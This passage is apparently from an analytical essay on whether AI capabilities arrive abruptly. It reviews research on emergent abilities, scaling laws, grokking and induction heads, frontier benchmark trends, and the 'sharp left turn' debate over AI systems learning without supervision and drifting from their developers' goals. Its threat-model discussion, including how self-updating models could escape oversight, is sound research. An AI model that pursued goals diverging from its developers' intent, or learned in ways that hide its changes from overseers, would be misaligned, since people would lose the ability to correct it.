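*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones, and collected dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest ones did much better.

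One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with 540 billion parameters and no major design change.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If each token has a chance p of being correct, and a benchmark gives credit only when all s tokens are correct, the score is roughly p to the power s. (This treats the errors as independent, which they aren't, but the approximation fits the published curves well.) The same arithmetic applies to a task with ten steps, all of which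 have to succeed:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

From the first row to the second, reliability at each step improves by less than a fifth, but success at the whole task improves more than fivefold.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Ability appeared to jump when they scored whole answers. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. They also gave the models many more problems and found that even the smallest models beat chance, at rates too low for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the jumps that researchers had identified by hand occurred under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the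 model ranks the right option first and none otherwise.

Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition, in which accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If we assume that answers have three digits and that errors are independent, these scores correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Per-digit accuracy therefore rises by about 19 percentage points for the first doubling in model size and 13 for each later one, so most of the apparent jump disappears.

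Many real tasks resemble an exact-match test, because a single failure ruins the whole attempt. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, therefore seems premature in suggesting that this result could put one worry about AI to rest. If breaking into a computer network takes ten steps, an attacker whose success rate rises from 11% to 60% has become far more dangerous, even if each step improved smoothly. The effect gets stronger as tasks get longer. With 100 steps, a system that is 95% reliable at each one succeeds 0.6% of the time, compared with 37% at 99% reliability and 90% at 99.9%.

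The finding does make such a jump easier to predict. Someone who measures the separate steps can calculate roughly when the whole task will become feasible, if the system can't correct its own mistakes. A system that notices a failed step and tries again will do better than the formula implies. A system that learns to do this could therefore improve at long tasks in many fields at once, and measurements of first attempts would give little warning.

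Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. In six of their BIG-Bench examples, the models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their scores were still near chance. But Wei and colleagues pointed out that scores also jump on tasks where the model only has to choose a label, so a long chain of steps can't fully explain the jumps. Schaeffer replies that choosing a label also involves a threshold, because the right option can gain probability slowly without changing the score until it overtakes the others. On tasks where LaMDA appeared to jump, the jump vanished when the researchers scored the model's probabilities instead of its choices.

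This doesn't work for every task. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, and compared them by their loss in predicting text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exams, the probability that the models gave to the correct choice showed the same threshold. Scores climbed gradually after that, so the curve bends sharply at the threshold but doesn't jump. One smooth measure, the Brier score, improved earlier, but Du's group argues that a better Brier score doesn't always mean that a model is better at the task.

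The 2025 review *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also concludes that smoother scoring removes some discontinuities but not others. So neither side was right about every case, and a reported jump is weak evidence of an abrupt change in ability until someone has rescored the same answers with a smoother metric.

### How smooth averages can hide abrupt skills

The loss is much more regular than the scores. For each prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Neural scaling laws are formulas for how the average loss falls as models get more parameters, data or computing power. The usual form is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size reduces the loss above some floor by the same percentage. Such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

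Scaling laws let a developer estimate a model's average loss before training it, but not which abilities the model will have. Suppose a skill helps predict only one token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then falls by 0.00005, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive the smooth average from abrupt skills. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given piece or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently useful pieces first. If the usefulness of the pieces follows a power law, the loss does too:

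$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_m - L_\infty \propto m^{-\alpha}$$

Here p is how often the k-th piece is useful, L_m is the average loss after the network has learned the first m pieces, and L_∞ is the floor. The second formula follows from the first because the loss above the floor comes from the pieces the network hasn't learned yet. If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, m is proportional to the size of the network. Michaud's group measured α at about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open models that come in many sizes. At that value, learning ten times as many pieces removes only about 17% of the loss above the floor.

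They then built an artificial problem with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, each requiring a network to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. On each subtask, the network made almost no progress for a while and then improved quickly. These improvements came at different times for different subtasks, so the network's average loss followed a smooth power law.

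This proves that a smooth average is compatible with abrupt skills, but the researchers designed the data to work that way. The evidence from language models is much weaker. In Pythia models of up to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens drops at one model size, but on most tokens it improves at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several learned pieces at once. They also tried to identify the pieces in the smallest model by grouping tokens whose loss depended on the parameters in a similar way. The group sizes declined with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory implied −1.08, and the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2. They write that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

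Later work found other problems with the quantisation model. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it accurately predicts how loss depends on the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. A skill can also appear suddenly without being indivisible. *Position* (2025) discusses simple layered networks in which each skill is learned along an S-shaped curve. The strength of a skill is the product of weights in successive layers, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the others. The weights hardly change when all of them are close to zero. As they grow, they speed up each other's growth, then level off once the network has the skill. An outside observer would see a long plateau and then a sudden improvement, although the weights had been growing all along.

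If the pieces are independent, the quantisation model counts against a sharp left turn. A growing network would make thousands of small jumps at scattered times, most with little effect outside one kind of prediction. A general jump would require many tasks to depend on the same missing piece, or on pieces learned close together. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the real pieces may depend on one another in a hierarchy, which their model leaves out. Such dependence could make many abilities arrive together, so the model can't settle whether a sharp left turn is likely.

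### What happens inside a network before a jump

In some small networks, researchers have observed the changes that lead up to a sudden gain in ability. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later learns the rule behind them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes how Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks soon got every training example right but were still guessing on new ones. After many more rounds of training on the same examples, they suddenly began to get the new ones right.

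In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one such network added numbers by representing them as angles and combining rotations. They could then measure how well the network would do if it used only this general method, and how much worse it would do without it. Both of these "progress measures" changed gradually long before the test score did. The researchers concluded that the network had been building the general method all along, and that the score jumped when it got rid of the memorised answers.

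So a sudden jump in a score can have a gradual cause. But these networks were tiny, and they trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. A large language model sees much of its text only once or a few times, so it has less opportunity to memorise everything first. Nanda's group also had to understand the method the network had learned before they could measure progress towards it, which nobody can do for an ability that no model has yet.

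Language models go through a sudden change of a different kind early in training. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are networks with components called attention heads. Each head determines which earlier tokens the network draws on. Suppose a story mentions Professor Okafor, and the word "Professor" appears again two pages later. One head has marked each token with the token before it. A second head, called an induction head, uses these marks to find the token that followed "Professor" last time, and the network predicts "Okafor". This works for any text that repeats itself, including strings that were not in the training data.

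*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises a study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Extra context had reduced loss by less than 0.15 before the change, and reduced it by about 0.4 afterwards. This means that extra context had multiplied the typical probability of the correct token by less than 1.2 before the change, and multiplied it by about 1.5 afterwards.

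The formation of induction heads is the best example so far of a single internal change that helps with many kinds of text at once, but it is far from a sharp left turn. It happens near the beginning of training, when the model can do very little, and the benefit is about the same in models of very different sizes. A model that has just acquired induction heads is better at continuing patterns, but it hasn't mastered any new field.

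In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since studied Pythia models with between 14 and 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random starting values. In each run, they looked for the point at which the model first completed a repeated string correctly. Larger models generally reached this point earlier, and some of the small ones never reached it. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model.

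They then took the copy from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with the patterns from just after it. This gave the earlier copy most of the missing skill. It evidently already had nearly everything the skill required, but its attention heads weren't drawing on the right tokens. In a related experiment on an artificial task, a network normally learned in a series of sudden jumps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right positions, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

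The DeepMind group had proposed a similar mechanism on a much larger scale, in which one missing skill holds a system back in many fields. Baherwani's group shows that the mechanism operates in narrow skills, such as copying a string or working out which person a missing word in a sentence refers to. They don't show that one set of attention patterns held back many unrelated abilities, and their largest model is thousands of times smaller than the largest recent language models.

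Whether a model acquires a skill can depend on its random seed, the number that determines its starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their seeds. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks doing well and others failing. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network at each size could therefore see a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

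The two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss, so harsh scoring didn't create them. The researchers also found one genuine threshold, at three layers. Networks with fewer layers never learned to handle longer numbers, while some runs with three layers suddenly did very well. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so a skill may become possible well below the size at which researchers first notice it.

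Training hundreds of large models would cost far too much, so Zhao's group started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, then retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the scores of the runs with 0.5 billion parameters split into two clusters, while the runs with 1.5 billion all scored at roughly the level of guessing or better. The failing runs scored close to zero, well below the 25% that guessing would give, because they didn't answer in the required format, so the abrupt gain was mostly in the ability to take a multiple-choice test.

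This kind of luck makes a single large training run harder to forecast. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion can alter the outcome as much as choosing new values for all the weights. A developer may be able to predict the average loss precisely and still not know whether a given run will acquire a skill that half of such runs do.

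### Why a network might switch solutions

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more general explanation of abrupt change. It is a Bayesian theory, so it treats learning as giving a probability to every possible setting of a network's parameters, with more for the settings that fit the data. A solution is a region of similar settings. The probability of the region is proportional to e to the power −F, where F is its free energy:

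$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss of the solution, and λ is its effective complexity. A low λ means that many nearby parameter settings work about equally well, so the parameters don't need precise tuning. With few examples, a simple solution can be favored over a more accurate one. As n grows, the first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy becomes more important than simplicity.

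Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and a complexity of 60. If n is the number of examples, B is better once its advantage in accuracy, 0.01n, exceeds its disadvantage in complexity, 50 log n. With natural logarithms, this happens at about n = 54,500. At 54,000 examples, the odds are about 126 to 1 in favour of A. At 55,000, with less than 2% more data, they are about 70 to 1 in favour of B.

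The loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 at the switch, but B may work in an entirely different way. An abrupt change inside a network could therefore barely show in the loss, the number developers watch most closely. Hong and Hong report a possible example in a model with 3.6 million parameters, whose use of words changed abruptly while its loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one tiny model and a few statistics chosen for the purpose. Hong and Hong also describe a mathematical analysis by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel that treats grokking in a two-layer network as a switch of this kind, from a solution that memorises to one that generalises.

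The theory has two important gaps. The formula assumes that training samples from all possible solutions, but gradient descent doesn't, so it could stay at A long after B had become preferable, or never find B. The formula also doesn't directly give the time when a network will switch during training, because n counts examples rather than training steps. Researchers have estimated λ while training small language models and found that it changes as the models go through known stages of learning, including when induction heads form. Nobody appears to have used λ to predict a new ability in a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). To calculate the crossing in advance, researchers would need to know the loss and complexity of a solution that the model hasn't found yet.

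### The record of frontier models

Nobody has done most of these experiments on the largest models, so the next best evidence is how their abilities have grown from one release to the next. Three measures are especially useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of interactive puzzles, all solvable by humans, in which the player has to discover the rules by trying things out.

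| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR time horizon | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | – | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – | 62.7% |

The Epoch index has risen steadily, with one change of pace in three and a half years and nothing like a jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The latest score, in Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), implies about 16 points a year since GPT-5. Because the index averages over so many tests, we would expect it to show a sudden improvement in most fields at once, but it could easily miss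 an abrupt gain in one field. Its units also have no natural meaning, so equal steps on the index needn't have equal consequences.

Time horizons have grown much faster, but regularly. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Readings from later in 2026 put the doubling time at about four months, which would still multiply the horizon by eight every year. Growth like this doesn't require any sudden change in ability. If a model makes a fatal mistake at some constant rate per hour of work, its horizon doubles whenever that rate halves. (METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.)

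METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), so METR could only estimate Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. If the ability to do long tasks has jumped since then, these tests couldn't have measured the jump. The smooth trend is therefore good evidence about the years up to early 2026 but almost no evidence about the months since.

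Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks much more abrupt. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the puzzle. This score is the one comparable with other models' scores. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

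The rise from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months has several possible explanations. The models may have become much better at learning unfamiliar rules, which would be relevant to whether a core exists. Developers may have trained them on similar puzzles once the test was public. Steady gains in reliability could also have produced a steep rise in the score, because later progress in a puzzle depends on earlier discoveries. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The Epoch index stayed close to its trend over the same period, so a very fast gain on one kind of problem didn't come with a comparable jump in capability overall.

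The gap between Astra's two scores may be the more worrying result. The model gained 37 percentage points from a change of software, with no change to its parameters. A developer who had tested it only with the standard harness would have badly underestimated what it could do with the other one. People who expect jumps only during gradient descent could easily overlook an abrupt gain after training.

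### One abrupt skill or many at once

There is now strong evidence that single skills can arrive abruptly, at least in small models, but little evidence that many skills arrive together. The common factor in benchmark scores doesn't establish whether any one model acquired its abilities at the same time.

The finding by Du's group that four benchmarks share a threshold is more relevant, but less impressive than it first appears. Two of the four are exams and two are versions of the same mathematics problems, so they cover only two kinds of task. The researchers tested their models only about once every 43 billion tokens, so many separate skills could have appeared one after another between tests. They suspect that these four tasks are harder than the other eight, in which case models could start to improve on them at a similar stage without any shared skill. Scores on a reading test with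 much the same multiple-choice format improved smoothly from the start, which suggests that learning the format wasn't the whole explanation.

Induction heads and missing attention patterns show how a general jump could happen. For this to cause a sharp left turn, a frontier model would have to be competent at the parts of many difficult tasks but lack one ability that all those tasks need. The missing ability could plausibly be reliably correcting its own mistakes or retaining what it learns. Finding out whether any such bottleneck remains requires evidence from current models, not toy networks.

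An experiment on a large model could test whether abilities arrive abruptly. Researchers would save copies of the model frequently during training and test each copy in several unrelated fields, giving credit for partial success. An abrupt general jump would become considerably more likely if programming, biology and negotiation all improved sharply between the same two copies, and did so again in runs with different random seeds. It would become more likely still if transplanting a few components from the later copy into the earlier one improved all three fields. If skills in different fields appeared at scattered times even in the largest models, and each transplant helped in only one field, an abrupt general jump would become much less likely.

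Developers could also test this by forecasting a new model's success at long tasks before training it, based on how reliably smaller models complete each step. If such forecasts were repeatedly accurate across many fields, that would suggest that jumps in the final scores come mostly from small gains at each step compounding over a long task. Repeated errors in one field would suggest that the model had acquired an unexpected skill there, while simultaneous errors in many fields would suggest a more general change. For the same reason, a rise of 15 points on the Epoch index between two models released a month apart would be far stronger evidence of a general jump than a rise of 60 percentage points on a single benchmark, provided that the new model used a similar amount of computing power and the gain was spread across the component tests.

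A new theorem about phase transitions deserves less weight if it concerns a single solution in a toy network, since most researchers already accept that single skills can arrive suddenly. It would matter more if it proved a limit on how many skills can depend on one change, or showed that such dependence grows with network size.

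## Testing whether an AI can keep learning without its trainers

Human brains are basically the same as they were 100,000 years ago, yet people have gone from making stone tools to nuclear weapons. People learned things during their lives and passed them on, so knowledge grew while the genome hardly changed. Soares expects many of the gains in AI to come in a similar way, from learning that happens outside gradient descent. Whether that could happen depends on why human abilities grew so quickly, and on whether the same process can work in AI systems.

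### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, agrees that human abilities rose sharply but attributes this to a weakness peculiar to evolution. An animal's brain makes billions of small adjustments over a lifetime, but nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies. Evolution changes only how common each gene is from one generation to the next. Humans got around this with culture, which passes some of what each generation learns to the next.

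Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of evolution. Even if only 1/10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. The arrival of culture would therefore look like a sharp left turn even if individual brains had been improving smoothly.

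He argues that AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, and they keep it. They train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, perfectly reusing the training of all earlier models would add only about 11% to the computing power spent training the newest one.

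Pope writes that to repeat the human jump, a developer would have to build one learner inside another, with an inner objective that doesn't mention human values. The developer would also have to give the inner learner about a billion times more optimisation than the outer one and leave it unsupervised. He thinks this would be a terrible idea even for someone who cared only about capability. Researchers have tried two-level training on a modest scale. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computing power on the inner level, and later work got about the same results with almost no inner level.

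He still thinks AI could progress very fast in two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out training data that give them new abilities, for example by running a rapid cycle of biological experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and thinks people can study both in current systems. He worries more about the data route, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its design, and a model that keeps refining its own data could drift in strange directions. But he expects this route to be limited, since theory in a new field doesn't get far without data from that field.

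### How much the human case can tell us

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) says that Pope's two routes look a lot like culture. AI systems that improve AI training resemble people working out how to teach others, and those that produce their own training data resemble parents preparing lessons for their children. Mowshowitz also sees no need for a billionfold gap, because the inner learner only has to be better at the relevant tasks than the outer process is at controlling it. If AI systems could do a human researcher's job at machine speed and in many copies, he would expect research to speed up by orders of magnitude.

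He also argues against the claim that evolution provides no evidence. Suppose that civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress to develop, and that people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. We would surely worry less about a sharp left turn, so the history we actually have must make one somewhat more probable. This is correct, but the increase could be small. If Pope has the mechanism right, we mainly learn from human history that a learner improves very quickly once it can keep lessons it used to lose. We would have to study AI systems themselves to find out whether they are in that position.

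Jan Kulveit, another critic of Pope, doubts that anyone understands the human case well enough to draw even this lesson. Animals pass on information in many ways besides their genes, including teaching and imitation. In parts of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it watches another monkey do so, which suggests plenty of capacity for copying. If preserving what individuals learn in a lifetime brought such a large advantage, it seems odd that other species did not gain it. Perhaps they lacked something else, such as fire or symbolic language. Or perhaps ideas began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, starting a second evolutionary search much faster than the genetic one. Kulveit also warns against inferring causes from modern humans. Our children absorb far more than young chimpanzees do, but that ability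 may be a result of thousands of generations of life with culture.

A reader objected that the animal channels are very weak compared with speech. Young beavers inherit a dam but no instructions, and imitation shows how to do something without showing why it works. This weakness makes Pope's mechanism more plausible, but his argument needs more than that, because his advice to ignore evolution depends on our understanding what caused the human jump. If archaeologists found that our ancestors passed on rich explanations for a million years before their abilities grew rapidly, that would badly damage his account and make it more likely that a single ingredient had been missing.

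Kulveit's argument is stronger when applied to AI. A model's parameters don't change in ordinary use, so whatever GPT-4 learned in one chat was gone in the next unless someone saved it, much as each generation of animals in Pope's argument loses what the last one learned. Developers therefore discard some learning, but probably nothing like a factor of 100,000, because a model learns little new from most conversations.

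### Whether humans stayed aligned with evolution

The other half of the analogy concerns goals. Soares defends it in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), where he separates a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that people don't literally pursue genetic fitness and often give it up for other things. He asks whether you would trade your enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a mechanism that served your genes better, and he says parents would still love children who exchanged their DNA for silicon. The strong claim is that an AI that cared about goodness only in the way we care about fitness would create a future with little good in it. He admits that this claim is more debatable.

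In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Jacob Cannell (2023) prefers to judge evolution by its results. There are more than 10,000 times as many humans as you would expect for a typical species of great ape. If intelligence tended to break the link with reproduction, we might have found the ruins of earlier intelligent species that stopped having children. Commenters replied that natural selection doesn't favour large populations. A gene will spread if its carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, even if it causes every member of the species to have fewer than before and drives the species to extinction. Cannell answers that humans do well by any reasonable measure, but his critics have a point about using population size to measure evolution's success.

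Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) uses a still broader measure. She suggests that natural selection favours whatever lasts, and that humanity may last a very long time and spread to other galaxies. But as a commenter observed, survival and expansion help with almost any goal. Our success at them is therefore weak evidence that we inherited a particular goal from evolution, and an AI that was very good at surviving wouldn't reassure its developers.

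*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Kaj Sotala, 2023) argues that fitness was never the target of natural selection. Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. After one round of breeding, each copy of the gene for pale colour has left 45 copies on average, and each copy of the gene for dark colour has left 32.5. These averages measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths, but the breeder was selecting for colour, not fitness. In the same way, natural selection favoured people who enjoyed sex and cared for their children, and we still do both. Sotala doesn't think contraception was a break from earlier behaviour either, since people have always limited their families, sometimes by infanticide or neglect, and foragers had fewer children than farmers. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained consistently for one thing will continue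 to pursue it.

These writers mostly agree that people kept their old drives, and that those drives now lead to behaviour nobody watching early humans could have foreseen. They disagree about what in this story corresponds to the developers' intentions, and more biology won't settle that. Sotala's version is encouraging for a developer who only wants a system to keep the motives that training gave it. But most developers also want those motives to have good results in a world that the system has changed, and human history is less encouraging about that.

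### Byrnes's three-part loop

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope has left out most of what made human learning powerful. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning and divides it into three parts: generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating them so that new ideas build on old ones. Pope's account of culture covers how people produce and transmit ideas, which language models also do well, but Byrnes thinks selection and accumulation matter more. He expects AI systems that do all three to go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge.

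Selection is easy when something outside the learner can judge its results perfectly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, because the rules determine who has won. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. No comparable judge exists for economics, military strategy or running a business. Yet people built modern mathematics without proof assistants, relying on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together.

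Pope had similarly argued that if a system can judge its outputs better than it can produce good ones, it can generate many, score them, and train on the best. Byrnes accepts this but adds that judgement can also improve without any outside source of right answers. People who think about mathematics for years get better at sensing which ideas are important. Without such improvement, a system training on its own best outputs would stall once its output was as good as its judgement.

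Selection can also rely on experiment. Natural selection uses only experiment, while most science combines it with discernment. Byrnes thinks a sceptic would greatly underrate discernment by judging it on the lack of progress in fields without hard tests, such as moral philosophy, though he sees some truth in that argument. Scientists differ enormously in how much they discover per measurement, and useful data often sit unnoticed in existing papers. He therefore rejects the idea that we could track an AI's knowledge by counting its experiments and training runs.

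He is right that such a count would be a poor warning sign. But Pope's limit still applies in the extreme case. An agent can't use discernment to work out a probability that existing data don't determine, and the world-model theorem implies that it needs such probabilities for long tasks.

Byrnes replaces evolution in the analogy with an imaginary designer called Ev. About 100,000 years ago, she designs the human brain, giving it a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain. She wants people to have high genetic fitness, and she adjusts her design until they do well in the Africa of that time. She then leaves them alone until 2025, when she returns to find them using contraception, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and exploring video games instead of the savannah. Her design hasn't changed, but people have invented options that her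 tests never included. In the analogy, Ev stands for AI programmers, a person's learning stands for AI training, and the 100,000 years stand for a period in which AI systems work things out with little supervision.

The story avoids Pope's main objection because it has no slow outer process that discards what the inner one learns. Byrnes concedes that it has an obvious weakness, since developers can watch their systems and Ev wasn't watching. Whether a system's goals would survive such a period is a separate question, on which he leans pessimistic. He uses "sharp left turn" for the transition from systems without the full loop to systems with it, and guesses that it might take a couple of years. He thinks this transition has nothing to do with making models larger. Like Soares, he distinguishes it from AI systems improving AI, which he compares to early humans breeding cleverer descendants.

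### How good the judge has to be

Suppose a system has 100 new ideas, of which 5 are sound. If its filter keeps 80% of the sound ideas and 1% of the unsound ones, the system adds 4 sound ideas and about 1 unsound one to its knowledge. If the filter instead keeps 10% of the unsound ideas, the system adds the same 4 sound ideas and 9 or 10 unsound ones.

Accumulation makes the difference much worse. Suppose the system starts with sound knowledge, each later idea builds on one idea from the previous round, and anything built on an unsound idea is also unsound. The share of newly stored ideas that are sound then develops like this:

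| Round | Filter keeps 1% of unsound ideas | Filter keeps 10% of unsound ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 30% |
| 2 | 77% | 11% |
| 3 | 76% | 4% |

With the better filter, the share settles at about 76%. With the worse one, it falls towards zero and the system fills its memory with unsound ideas. To avoid this, a filter must keep less than 4% of unsound ideas. That threshold is the 80% chance of keeping a sound idea multiplied by the 5% of ideas that would be sound if they all had sound foundations. A filter that keeps 5% of unsound ideas is therefore too weak, while one that keeps 3% lets the system go on indefinitely, with about 26% of its new ideas sound.

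So a gradual improvement in judgement could turn a system that degrades when left alone into one that keeps learning. Mowshowitz suspects that judging doesn't have to be easier than generating, as long as the system can tell useful outputs from useless ones at all. The arithmetic supports this only in part, because a weak ability to tell them apart isn't enough. A better generator would also help, since with 20 sound ideas in every 100 the filter could keep up to 16% of the unsound ones. Real systems could do better than this model by rechecking old ideas and deleting the bad ones, as scientists do when they revise textbooks. They could also do worse, if the blind spots that produce an error also stop them from noticing it.

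### Memory and continual learning in 2026

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models didn't have the full loop to any significant degree. A model could detect that an idea made no sense, but it couldn't remove the idea from its permanent knowledge. It could accumulate new knowledge only within its context window, the limited stretch of text it can use at one time, or when its developers trained it.

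Researchers call this problem continual learning. For agents, which are language models that act by using tools, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines it as using experience and feedback to update a model's parameters, a persistent memory outside the model, or both. Updating the parameters can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages old abilities, while updating only the external memory leaves the parameters unchanged.

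*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports large gains from an external memory. After each attempt, an agent based on Mistral Large was told whether it had succeeded and given corrections. Storing what it learned raised its single-attempt success rate to 2.6 times that of an agent with a fixed set of reference documents. The method solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 also improved. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) instead updated a model's parameters while it was in use. On one adversarial task, these updates helped more in later situations than keeping the experience in context did, and caused less forgetting. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) compares the two methods and suggests that training with automatically checkable rewards can improve how agents use what they have retained.

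Models can now accumulate lessons after their original training, at least on a modest scale. But in *Learning on the Job* the verdicts and corrections came from outside the agent, and checkable rewards also depend on an outside judge, so these results are weak evidence that a model can do its own selecting.

Even with good feedback, it is hard for an agent to judge whether a lesson will help with later problems. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that repairs programs and stores what it learns as written skills. A rule learned from one type of bug can later appear in the agent's instructions for a different type, where it may not fit. The agent can test a new rule only on the types of problem it has already met, and open-ended learning consists largely of new types. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents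 can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments. It also points out that many benchmarks test whether an agent remembers its past but not whether the memory makes it act better.

Learning through written notes bypasses gradient descent, as Soares feared. But people can read the notes, delete them, or give them to a fresh copy of the model and see what changes. Ev had no such record of what her humans were thinking. People would lose much of this advantage if the model instead updated its parameters during use, because nobody can yet read most of what a network has stored in its parameters.

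### What AI-led research has achieved

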